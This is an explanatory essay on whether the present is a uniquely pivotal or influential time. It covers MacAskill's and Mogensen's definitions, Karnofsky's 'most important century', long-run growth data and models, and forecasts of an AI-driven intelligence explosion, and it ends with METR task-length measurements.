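# Whether we live at a uniquely pivotal time, and what that means for choosing where to work

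## What it means to call a period pivotal

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that people alive today live at the most influential time in all of human history, past and future. The phrase comes from the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017). In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history" and concluded that no part of ethics matters more than the part about future generations. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he called the present "the hinge of history". He argued that science and technology were changing the world faster than ever, and that if people acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" and could spread through the galaxy. He went further in a talk at the Oxford Union in June 2015, where he said it now seemed fairly likely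 that the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings, in which case this may be the critical period in the history of the universe.

William MacAskill brought these passages together in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). MacAskill is an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good. He admired Parfit, but he points out that in print Parfit asserts the claim while discussing other things, with no argument for or against it. Parfit did argue for it in the 2015 talk, saying that a large asteroid or some other disaster could soon end human history, and that people spread over several planets would be safer from many such dangers. He never settled exactly what he was claiming, though. "Important", "decisive" and "critical" are not obviously the same property, and "the next few centuries"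 is much longer than "now".

All three statements rely on the ideas of longtermism and existential risk. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that an action's far-future effects matter more to its value than anything else about it. The usual argument for longtermism is based on the number of people still to come. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, and even at a billion people per century, far fewer than now, that makes 10,000 trillion people. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a totalitarian order that never ends. Many longtermists work on existential risk, but *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues on longtermist grounds that it shouldn't be the sole priority, because many interventions can shape the far future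 in other ways.

Longtermism also does not imply that the present is special. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the forum post he later developed into his chapter, MacAskill (2019) remarked that the longtermists around him generally gave the hinge claim a probability above 10%, and he thought many gave it more than 30%. He found this striking because a longtermist can believe that the decisive moment is centuries away and prepare for it.

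### Five claims under one description

Someone who calls the present a turning point may mean only that a great deal is changing. This is the easiest of the claims to establish and the least informative, since even large changes can make little difference to the distant future.

The speaker may also mean that the period is dangerous, with a high chance of catastrophe, above all extinction, compared with other periods. But MacAskill argues that if the danger stays just as high forever, humanity cannot expect a very long future, and the reason for thinking that survival now has enormous value no longer holds. And if nobody can reduce the danger, knowing that it is high does not help anyone decide what to do.

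A period is pivotal when the long-run future depends unusually strongly on what happens in it, whether or not anyone alive at the time knows this. Temporary extinction risk could make a period pivotal, and so could lock-in, in which some arrangement of power or values becomes entrenched and shapes the future indefinitely. A period is influential when each unit of effort spent in it does an unusual amount of expected good, meaning the average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The strongest claim is that no other period has been or will be as influential as ours.

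MacAskill's imagined cases show that these properties can occur separately. In one, a hunter-gatherer has an opportunity to shape the entire future of the human race but no means of discovering it. That time is pivotal, but it need not be eventful, and it is not influential, because nobody living then can turn resources into large amounts of expected good. In another, someone in 1910 knows what Hitler will go on to do and has a chance to talk him out of politics, but does not take it. This person changes nothing but still counts as highly influential, because the measure is what one can do. Finally, suppose the present is the most influential time in history because of certain opportunities to safeguard the future. A farmer in the Central African Republic today has no access to them, so how influential the present is does not matter in practice for the farmer.

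A period can also be influential without being pivotal, because inexpensive ways of helping people alive at the time count towards its influence. MacAskill gives the example of smallpox eradication, which was enormously cost-effective in the 1970s, although he doubts that donors at the time could have identified it in advance. He believes that the best opportunities usually concern the long run, but that is a separate belief about the world and not part of the definition of "influential".

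### MacAskill's definition

The chapter defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good one can do by directly spending a unit of resources at that time rather than investing it. The 2019 post has a comparative version that is perhaps easier to apply. One time is more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources, to be spent on direct work, to a longtermist living at the first time than to one living at the second. MacAskill's proposed unit is one megajoule of stored, usable energy, which might take the form of grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

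The idea has a place in a simple model by the economist Philip Trammell, who studies when philanthropists should spend. Write the expected good done at time *t* as

*V*(*t*) = *a*(*t*) × *u*(*x*),

where *x* is the amount spent, *u* is a curve that flattens as spending rises (each further pound does less than the one before), and *a*(*t*) is a scale factor for the quality of the opportunities at that time. Influentialness is *a*(*t*). A philanthropist may therefore do more good in a less influential year simply by having more to spend in it, which is why the definition bears on the choice between giving now and giving later.

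MacAskill stresses that the concept concerns the good people can do, not the good they actually do, hence the verdict on the bystander of 1910. It also depends on what they know. He acknowledges in his post that the word "influential" covers both how pivotal a moment is and how much people can do about it. The fate of the species might depend on what people do in a particular age, yet those people might be so bad at predicting the results of their actions, or so confused about values, that they would do better to pass their resources to wiser successors in a less pivotal age. MacAskill would not call such an age exceptionally influential.

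The probabilities in "expected good" are also our own, even when we assess people who will know more than we do. This is the ordinary way to value information. Suppose a donor thinks she has a 60% chance of using a unit of resources well, that a unit used well is worth 1 and a unit used badly 0, and that some future person has an 80% chance. She currently expects the unit to be worth 0.6 in her hands and 0.8 in the other person's, so she should hand it on, even if doing so loses up to 0.2 in value. The same calculation applies when the options themselves may change. If her best option is worth 1, and a successor's will be worth 2 or 0.5 with equal probability, the successor's expected value is 1.25 and she should wait. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the successor's expected value is 0.65 and she should spend now.

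Finally, only direct spending counts, not investment. Investment includes saving money so that it grows and spending time to increase the number of impartial altruists, people who give equal weight to everyone's welfare, whenever they live. If investment counted, earlier generations would nearly always rank as more pivotal, because they could let their money compound and leave it to whichever later generation had the best use for it.

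### From times to persons, and the hypothesis itself

The 2019 post compared times, mostly centuries, whereas the chapter compares persons at times. In Trammell's model, each term then applies to a particular person at a particular date, so the model covers who should receive resources as well as when to spend them. The case of the farmer is one reason for the change, and population is another. The twentieth century may have mattered more than the seventeenth, but about a fifth as many people were alive in the seventeenth, so a single altruist could perhaps have had more direct effect then. The philosopher Toby Ord made a related point in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. He wrote that roughly one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the present century makes up far more of human history counted in lives than in years. MacAskill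 agreed that there was a strong case for counting persons and restated his claim accordingly.

The final version of the hypothesis is that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. MacAskill suggests reading "among the very most influential" as "among the top million", though he thinks the exact figure matters little. About eight billion people are alive today, so at most one in eight thousand of them could be in the top million. On that reading, "we" can only mean a small group with unusual knowledge, money or position, not a whole generation.

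MacAskill also states a restricted version, that we are among the very most influential people who will live over the next thousand years, a population of billions to hundreds of billions. Greg Lewis, a commenter on the 2019 post, had objected that for practical purposes it hardly matters how the present compares with the Stone Age or with a million years from now, because nobody can send resources to either. MacAskill largely accepts this. The restricted version is much more plausible before looking at any evidence, and it is the one that someone deciding between spending and saving needs to assess. He still considers the full version because some people believe it. On the view he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the arrival of superintelligent AI decides the whole future of civilisation, so anyone who holds that view is committed to more than the milder claim that the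 present matters a great deal.

Both versions differ from Parfit's claim in two ways. Parfit spoke of the next few centuries, whereas MacAskill asks about people now living, because someone deciding what to do today has as much reason to save for a peak in a hundred years as for one in a thousand. Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, identified a deeper difference in his reply, *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022). MacAskill's hypothesis includes the claim that humanity will in fact have an astronomically large future. Mogensen points out that anyone who knew the hypothesis to be true would know that humanity was not about to die out, and so would see no urgency in preventing extinction. For Parfit, the hinge was precisely the time when preventing extinction is most urgent. Mogensen proposes requiring only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical, which is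 compatible with a serious chance that there will be none. This change matters a good deal to MacAskill's argument that the hypothesis starts from a tiny probability.

MacAskill concluded in the chapter that his hypothesis was quite unlikely to be true. But in 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that the next five or ten years "really are a special time" because of AI. This shift in his view doesn't require a change in the definition.

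### What the definition leaves open

Mogensen begins his criticism of the definition with a puzzle about how anyone today could be more influential than people in the past, who shaped the opportunities, beliefs and aims of everyone now alive. The answer has to be that MacAskill uses "influential" in a technical sense. He classes whatever past people achieved through their effect on us as investment, and he does not count investment as influence. Much therefore depends on exactly how he defines these terms.

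It is unclear whose beliefs should determine how influential people are. MacAskill rates educated Europeans of 1600 as less influential than people today, largely because they knew so little science. Yet he also says that the probabilities are ours, and by our probabilities people in 1600 may have had excellent options without knowing it. For instance, urging midwives and surgeons to wash their hands would have had high expected value given what we believe, but no particular value given what they believed. The word "can" is also unclear. MacAskill thinks that moral progress is the most important reason why influence has grown, but people with a mistaken morality can still choose the best option, even if they are less likely to.

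Mogensen proposes a repair for both problems, which he credits to a referee and Ben Eggleston. We suppose that the past person had tried to do the most good, use that person's own beliefs to work out what he or she would have chosen, and then use our beliefs to judge how good the choice was. This handles the earlier cases correctly, because the hunter-gatherer would have missed the opportunity even while trying, and the bystander of 1910 would have spoken up. However, the definition now depends on what people would do if they tried, rather than on what they can do. And because only direct spending counts, we have to imagine people who want to do good specifically by spending directly. That is a peculiar aim, though Mogensen does not think it defeats the proposal.

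He finds the distinction between spending and investing harder to fix. MacAskill classes time spent winning over new altruists as investment. But as an example of something influential a person in 1600 might have done, he gives shaping the values of the age, perhaps through religious institutions, and he apparently counts that as direct. The two classifications don't strictly contradict each other, since one can improve a society's values (by ending judicial torture, say) without making anybody an impartial altruist, but the boundary is a strange one. It also leaves unclear how to class money, as opposed to time, spent on recruiting altruists, or efforts to make existing altruists more powerful. The natural rule would be to count anything done for the sake of a distant payoff as investment. MacAskill cannot adopt it, because everything a longtermist does for the far future would then be investment,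 with nothing left to compare it to.

The last ambiguity is whether calling one time more influential than another means that direct spending does more good in it or that direct spending beats investing by a wider margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of resources did 1 unit of good in 1600 whether it was spent directly or invested, and does 10 today either way. Influence has then risen tenfold on the first reading but has not changed on the second, and someone choosing today between spending and investing has no reason to prefer either. Mogensen thinks that MacAskill's historical comparisons use the first reading, while the decision they are meant to inform depends on the second. He seems right. His doubts about what counts as investment also apply outside philanthropy, since a decade that a scientist spends teaching younger scientists could count as investment or as direct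 work.

### Karnofsky's "most important century"

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has popularised a looser notion on his blog, Cold Takes. *The "most important century" blog post series* argues that this century could be the most important ever for humanity because of AI that automates scientific and technological progress, which he calls PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"). He means that people alive today have a chance to affect huge numbers of future people, provided they understand the situation well enough to find helpful actions, and not just that many large events will happen. MacAskill would make that understanding part of the measure of how pivotal a period is, whereas for Karnofsky a century can be the most important one even if its inhabitants never work out what to do.

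A companion page, *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, distinguishes two meanings. In the first sense, this is the century in which humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events, so it is the best opportunity they will ever have to influence what comes after them. In the second sense, it is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because values become locked in this century and last for billions of years. If something like PASTA arrives this century, Karnofsky gives the first at least a 50% chance and the second at least 25%, though he does not mean these figures to be precise. He responds to the objection that earlier centuries mattered more because they shaped this one by arguing that their effects were too chaotic for anyone to have foreseen.

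Claims like this are easy to make about many periods. Karnofsky imagines bacteria claiming to live in the most important five-billion-year period, the first complex animals in the most important eon, a witness of the Scientific Revolution in the most important millennium, and, in 2080, a person made of software in the most important decade. He says all of them could be right, and they could, partly because each period falls within the one before and partly because each speaker has a different kind of successor in mind. He admits that he chose the phrase "most important" mainly as a wake-up call, and that he would stand by the general idea even if something more remarkable happened five billion years from now. Evidence against the literal claim would therefore not count for much against the view he most wants to convey.

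Suppose two people expect the same future. Both think that AI will automate research in the 2070s, and that by 2100 conscious beings made of software will run most of the world's affairs. Both also think that people alive before the handover can help shape it, and that the new civilisation's values will stay open to change until a settlement in the 2300s fixes them for good. One of them uses Karnofsky's first meaning and says that the twenty-first century is the most important, while the other uses his second meaning and says that it is the twenty-fourth. Because they expect the same events, they could not settle their disagreement with a bet.

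## Economic growth and the comparison with the industrial revolution

However "most important" is defined, the present is measurably unusual in how fast the economy grows. The longest usable record is in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), for which David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, compiled estimates of gross world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. His series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is four million people living on $400 each. By 1820 the total was $741 billion, and by 2019 it was $73.6 trillion. Growth averaged about 0.05% a year for nearly twelve thousand years and about 2.3% a year for the next two hundred. Today it is nearer 3.5%, partly because poorer countries are catching up with richer ones.

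These rates are easier to compare as doubling times. An economy's doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by its annual percentage growth rate.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Increase over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 690 years | 10% |
| 2% | about 35 years | 7-fold |
| 3.5% | about 20 years | 31-fold |
| 30% | under 3 years | 250-billion-fold |

According to Roodman's figures, the world economy doubled about nine times from 10,000 BCE to 1820, and between six and seven times from 1820 to 2019.

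### Why growth at this rate has to stop

The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, argued that such growth cannot last even ten thousand years. His arithmetic, quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, assumes that the world economy doubles roughly every fifteen years. Ten thousand years of that would multiply it by 10²⁰⁰, and our galaxy contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. MacAskill makes the same argument with a slower rate of 2% a year, which would multiply output by about 10⁸⁶ over the same period. By his count, that is 10¹⁹ economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. Other galaxies would not help, because nobody could reach them in that time.

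In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates that 2% annual growth would hit the limit after 8,200 years, when output would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times today's, or more than one present-day world economy per atom. His estimate of the number of atoms is higher than the one MacAskill's result implies, and would give about 10¹⁶ economies per atom after ten thousand years. The difference does not matter much, since an economy growing at 2% a year grows a thousandfold in about 350 years. Energy may run short sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would require the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

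In a post on Econlib (2009), the economist Bryan Caplan objected that economics is about value, not matter. He saw no reason why growth of 1% or even 10% could not continue forever inside simulations if people accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes for real ones. Hanson doubts that people would value virtual experiences so highly, however enjoyable they were. Caplan is right that output can grow without using more material, but with a constant population, ten thousand years of 2% growth would require the average person's consumption to become 10⁸⁶ times as valuable as it is now. Nobody has proved that this is impossible, so the argument gives strong reason to expect growth to slow but does not prove that it will.

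If the presumption is correct, growth like today's can fill only a tiny part of a long future. Ten thousand years is 0.001% of the billion years the Earth should stay habitable. Karnofsky concludes that this will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. Faster growth would reach the limits earlier. An economy that doubled every year could do so for about 250 years at most, and one that doubled every month for about 20. He allows that the total number of fast-growing centuries could be much larger if civilisation repeatedly collapsed and recovered.

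MacAskill thinks this is the best argument that the present is unusually influential. A few inventions, such as an especially dangerous weapon or a very capable AI, may decide how the future goes, and people are more likely to discover them when inventing things quickly. He adds that anyone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should think there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential ten thousand years. This step assumes that there will be only one such period, so Karnofsky's exception is a problem for it.

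### Whether every view of the future is strange

Many people distrust any theory that makes their own time special. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky says he shared this distrust for years. He thinks AI may automate research this century, and that if it does, our descendants, biological or digital, could begin to spread through the galaxy soon afterwards. He grants that this sounds like a delusion of grandeur, but argues that the alternatives are no less strange.

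A cautious person might think that people will eventually settle the galaxy, but only after 500 years, or after 100,000 years in which civilisations fall and rise again. Karnofsky plots both futures on a timeline of the galaxy's history, where they differ from his own view by less than one pixel. In both futures, the people alive now are still among the first of a vast number, at the start of the short period in which a nearly lifeless galaxy fills up.

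A sceptic might say that humanity will never settle space, perhaps because it is impossible, nobody will want to, or humanity will die out first. Karnofsky gives these possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%, but he thinks calling them overwhelmingly likely would take a strange confidence about technology and human choices. The sceptic also has to account for the growth record. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he points out that if growth only slows from here, we live at the tail end of the fastest growth that will ever occur.

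He thinks our situation itself is odd, because space travel looks feasible and yet the galaxy looks empty. He favors the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean our species has already passed the most improbable steps. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his view substantially, because whatever had kept other species from spreading would probably stop ours too.

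This is a good reply to anyone who rejects Karnofsky's view merely because it makes our time special, but it gives the view itself less support. The pixel in the cautious version covers about 4,000 generations, and most of them could reasonably leave the decisive work to a later one. Karnofsky concedes that this version is less urgent for people alive now. A sceptic can also accept that today's growth is highly unusual in history and still deny that the distant future depends on it.

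### What the industrial revolution changed

The industrial revolution, which historians usually date in Britain to about 1760–1830, is the best-documented case of a jump in growth. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Luke Muehlhauser chose six measures of human wellbeing and power that scholars have estimated back to 1000 BCE.

Before the industrial revolution, average life expectancy varied between about 25 and 30 years. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak, a gain more than seven times the size of that earlier range. Muehlhauser uses the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates of output per person, which stay between $90 and $200 a year from ancient times to 1800, then rise to $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. Nearly everyone had lived in extreme poverty for nearly all of history, but the share of people who did began to fall.

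The other three measures concern what people are able to do. The first is the energy each person captures in food, fuel and raw materials. The second is war-making capacity, which he uses as a proxy for technology in general, reasoning that a society able to fly bombs across the world within hours can move people and goods just as fast. The third is the share of people living in democracies, which was 0.69% in 1800. All three rose slowly for millennia and then shot up after 1800.

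Major historical events hardly show on these charts. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population, Genghis Khan's conquests 9.5% and the Second World War 2.9%, but none of them caused a lasting change in the trends. He therefore uses the industrial revolution as his benchmark and calls a change of similar size "transformative". Transformative AI is AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is a demanding standard, and he notes that even a universal cure for cancer would add only 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States.

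The data have large gaps. Muehlhauser found no long-run figures for happiness or the quality of people's relationships, and the energy and war-making estimates cover only the leading regions of East and West. The money figures are also rough. Roodman's $400 for bare subsistence is at least twice DeLong's highest estimate of average output before 1800, though both use 1990 dollars. Muehlhauser assumes, but does not claim to show, that the industrial revolution caused the changes that followed. He mostly sets aside the agricultural revolution, its closest rival in size, because so little evidence about wellbeing survives from that time.

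Output per person also makes the period before the industrial revolution look more stagnant than it was. A post by DeLong quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who says that incomes were flat then because the population grew, not because technology failed to progress. Better techniques fed more people, so total output rose while income per person did not. Total output is therefore the better guide to how fast human capabilities were growing.

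### Whether anyone in 1780 could have steered it

A change can be enormous without giving anyone much influence in MacAskill's sense. A donor in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go better would probably have struggled, even if they had noticed what was happening. Historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, although according to Muehlhauser they seem to agree that several factors had to coincide. Heron of Alexandria built a working steam engine in antiquity and no industrial revolution followed, presumably because other conditions were missing. A donor who backed steam power in 1780 would have been supporting one of several factors, with no good way of knowing what the others were or what they would do in combination.

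Such a donor might still have done great good by luck. Muehlhauser gives the later example of the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution. Some people credit that work with saving over a billion lives, but the foundation could not have known that its grants would achieve so much. Such luck does not count as influence. With hindsight, we could no doubt draw up an excellent plan for 1780, but at least on Mogensen's repaired definition, that would not count either unless a well-meaning person of the time would have chosen it.

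The industrial revolution may not have been pivotal. If industry would have arisen somewhere within another two centuries, the delay would be trivial in a future of a billion years. The revolution was pivotal only if something lasting depended on when it came, who industrialised first, or which values spread with it. We can therefore use the comparison to estimate how large a coming change might be, but to argue that people today are influential, we also have to show that these people can foresee the change's effects well enough to improve them.

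### Growth modes and accelerating growth

Two rival descriptions of economic history bear on whether another jump is likely. Hanson proposed one in a 2000 paper, which Roodman (2020) summarises in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Hanson treats world output over two million years as the sum of several components, each growing exponentially (at a constant percentage rate) but with a different starting size and speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one component starts at 1,000 and doubles every thousand years, while another starts at 1 and doubles every hundred. For centuries the total grows at roughly the slow rate. After about 1,100 years the fast component overtakes the slow one, and the growth rate of the whole economy rises sharply.

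Hanson describes toolmaking, farming and industry as successive modes of economic growth, each faster than the one before. Based on the size of these speedups, he suggested that the economy would double in a matter of days under the next mode, which is a lot to infer from so few transitions.

Roodman's description has no separate modes. Growth simply speeds up as the economy gets larger. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, his model is

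*g* = *s* × *y*ᴮ,

where *y* is gross world product, *g* is its growth rate, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to size. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half, and the next doubling takes only about 68% as long. The last one in his data took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. At that ratio the next would take 13 years and the one after that 9, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 years. Whenever *B* is above 0, output reaches infinity on a definite date.

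The economic reason for the acceleration is that any number of people can use an idea at once. A larger population has more ideas, and these raise output, which feeds a still larger population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

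Roodman added randomness to his model to represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions, hoping this would make an explosion to infinite output possible rather than inevitable. Starting from the economy of 2019, the fitted model still gives a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and a chance of about one in 10⁶⁹ that no explosion ever comes. Roodman does not believe that output can be infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and could speed up enormously, perhaps through AI, or collapse.

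Roodman found that actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his simulated histories. But when he estimated the model on earlier data alone, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions, which suggests that the nineteenth century did break with the past. He also found that growth since 1990 has been slower than the model implies.

### Garfinkel's criticism

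Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that the early data can support any such curve. He examined the economist Michael Kremer's claim, from a well-known 1993 paper, that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century, so that *B* is 1. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The better-grounded archaeological evidence was, if anything, slightly at odds with the claim. Garfinkel agrees that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a long acceleration does. He also suspects that Kremer's theory exaggerates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times.

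This weakens the more confident statements of the idea. *1960*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, claims that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods could have predicted infinite growth for around the early twenty-first century. No Egyptian had the data to do this, and reliable data for the period still don't exist. Roodman's simulations don't support such a precise prediction either. Of twenty simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE, one explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have not done so by 5000 CE. Agreement between studies may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because they share sources. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rises roughly in line with the size of the economy, but it uses DeLong's estimates, which Hanson had also relied on.

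Roodman replied in the discussion of Garfinkel's post that what matters is whether *B* is above 0, not whether it is 1, because any positive value leads to infinity. Another commenter accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, since a 50% error in the population of the year 1 would undo the apparent acceleration. But he argued that discarding them removes evidence on both sides. He thought steady acceleration was the simpler hypothesis and fit the more reliable data since 1500 better than a series of separate exponential modes. A third participant gave simplicity little weight here and found specific explanations of what caused each jump more convincing than a smooth curve. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

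Garfinkel seems to have the stronger argument about the ancient data, and Roodman's point about *B* is correct but does not improve the data. The dispute does not affect the limits-to-growth argument, which depends only on the present growth rate. But if the curve before 1500 is largely guesswork, a forecast of another growth explosion has to be based on a particular cause, such as AI that does research, rather than on a ten-thousand-year trend.

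There are also reasons to expect growth to slow. Prosperity used to bring larger populations, but in most of the world people now have fewer children as they get richer, so higher output no longer leads to more people and, through them, more ideas. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth falls from 1% to 0.7% a year by 2100. Given this and the end of catch-up growth in poorer countries, Roodman says a reasonable forecast from present conditions would be world growth of 2.5% a year or less. MacAskill, citing the economist Charles Jones, says demographic change may even make growth negative by the end of the century. New ideas also seem to be getting harder to find, although Roodman shows output can still accelerate while returns to research fall, provided all the inputs grow together.

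A slowdown in economic growth would count against a growth explosion, but it would make the last two centuries stand out even more. It would also keep humanity on Earth longer. MacAskill thinks people may well remain mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years.

### An era or a century

MacAskill's main reservation about the growth argument is that it singles out a few centuries or millennia, not the present century. As a rough calculation, suppose that a single invention will settle the future, and that it is equally likely to come in any of the about 234 doublings of output left before Karnofsky's limit. At 2% growth a year, a century contains just under three doublings, so the chance that the invention comes in the next hundred years is a little over 1%. That is far above one in ten million, the share of a billion-year future that one century makes up, but it leaves nearly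 99% for later centuries. If growth accelerates sharply instead, most of the remaining doublings could fall within a few decades. The case for this century in particular therefore depends on acceleration, which is the more doubtful part of the record.

MacAskill also thinks that fast change may leave longtermists with less to do. Very long projects are easier to plan and fund in a stable world, and because most people care mainly about their own lifetimes, many of the best ones have not been taken up. Rapid change removes this advantage. Over 300 years, the economy would grow by about a sixth at the average growth rate before 1820, but would become roughly a thousand times larger at the average rate since then, with technologies that nobody could have allowed for. This is a serious difficulty for anyone founding an institution or an endowment meant to last for centuries, but less so for people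 trying to prevent a disaster that could happen within the next twenty years, since they do not need to forecast nearly so far ahead.

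## Whether AI makes the coming decades such a transition

AI could restore the old feedback between population and ideas, because a company can run as many copies of a capable program as its computers allow, and AI systems that do research can help build their successors. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by this feedback.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI will bring a century's worth of technological progress, at the pace of the last hundred years, in under ten years. Their estimate assumes that developers keep scaling AI up and do not collectively agree to slow down.

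### From AI researchers to faster technology

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort, measured by the number of remote human researchers it would take to make the same contribution, grows at least 25-fold a year. A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400%, about 600 times the human rate. Each year, the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. GPT-3.5, for instance, cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04.

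The ratio makes little difference while AI does little of the research. As an invented example, suppose humans contribute 100 units of effort and AI contributes 1. The total rises from 101 to 129 after one year and to 733 after two, by which time most of it comes from AI. So the argument depends on AI reaching parity, meaning that AI systems can together do almost all the thinking that research requires, and on growth continuing afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider parity likely within two decades and possible well within one. In their example, AI starts out equivalent to 100,000 expert researchers. Growing 25-fold a year, it would overtake the world's roughly ten million human researchers in about a year and a half.

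Growth may not continue at that rate. The largest training runs can grow by perhaps another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on electricity and other inputs, which would take about six years at the recent rate of 4.5-fold a year. After that, progress would have to come mainly from better software. AI might also provide this through what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms and the improved algorithms make AI a better researcher, without any added hardware.

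Such a loop can also slow down and stop. Suppose the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, the second improves it by only 50%, and each later gain is half the one before. Performance then never reaches five times its starting level. For progress to be both fast and sustained, each doubling of research effort must at least double software performance, many times in a row. Studies of several kinds of software suggest that it usually does, and on that basis MacAskill and Moorhouse give a loop with accelerating progress roughly even odds.

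A century of progress in a decade does not require the loop, however. Going ten times as fast for ten years takes far more than ten times the effort, because discoveries get harder as a field advances and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total effort would have to rise at least 600-fold over the decade, or 10,000-fold once they allow for physical experiments and equipment. They project growth in effort well above both figures.

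| Research effort over the decade after parity | Increase |
|---|---|
| Needed if thinking alone drives progress | 600-fold or more |
| Needed with an allowance for experiments and equipment | 10,000-fold |
| Projected if training runs stop growing and there is no feedback loop | 10 million-fold |
| Projected if training runs keep growing and there is a feedback loop | 100 trillion-fold |

(Another passage in the paper gives the lower projection as ten billion-fold, which would only widen the margin.)

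### Experiments, factories and human decisions

The 10,000-fold requirement is the least reliable number in the table. Research needs laboratories and pilot plants as well as thought, and some experiments cannot be hurried. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill gives the example of a trial of how diet early in life affects life expectancy, which would ideally run for 70 years. He and Moorhouse assume, without deriving it from data, that a further tenfold increase in thinking makes up for such delays. In a field where physical work strictly limits progress, no amount of extra thinking would be enough.

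They have two main replies. First, abundant thinking makes experiments more productive. AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, reuse old data and replace some laboratory work with simulation. Investors would also have strong reasons to pay for more laboratories. This reply seems right for materials science and much of biochemistry, but less so for drug trials. Second, overall progress is an average. Even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth.

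However, the second reply means that "a century in a decade" could be true of a decade that was not transformative in Muehlhauser's sense. A century of progress concentrated in mathematics and software might barely affect life expectancy, energy use or income per person, which are among the measures that make the industrial revolution stand out.

Physical production might speed up later. So far, people have had to work alongside machines, so adding machines without adding workers has brought smaller and smaller gains. If robots could replace nearly all skilled labour, factories could make the robots, power plants and chips for more factories, and industry could double many times without running short of workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion and expect it to start fairly gradually, since people would have to help build the first robots.

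Human decision-making would not speed up to match technological progress. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The United States would drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the US would probably have taken a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours. A decade like that might be more pivotal than ours without being more influential in MacAskill's sense, because people would have so little time to work out what to do. Anyone who had prepared would be better placed.

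### How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, this length was doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although a correction in March 2026 lowered the estimated task lengths for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% chance of completing a task of about twelve hours and an 80% chance of completing one of about 70 minutes. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring lengths above 16 hours, a level that Claude Mythos Preview reached in spring 2026.

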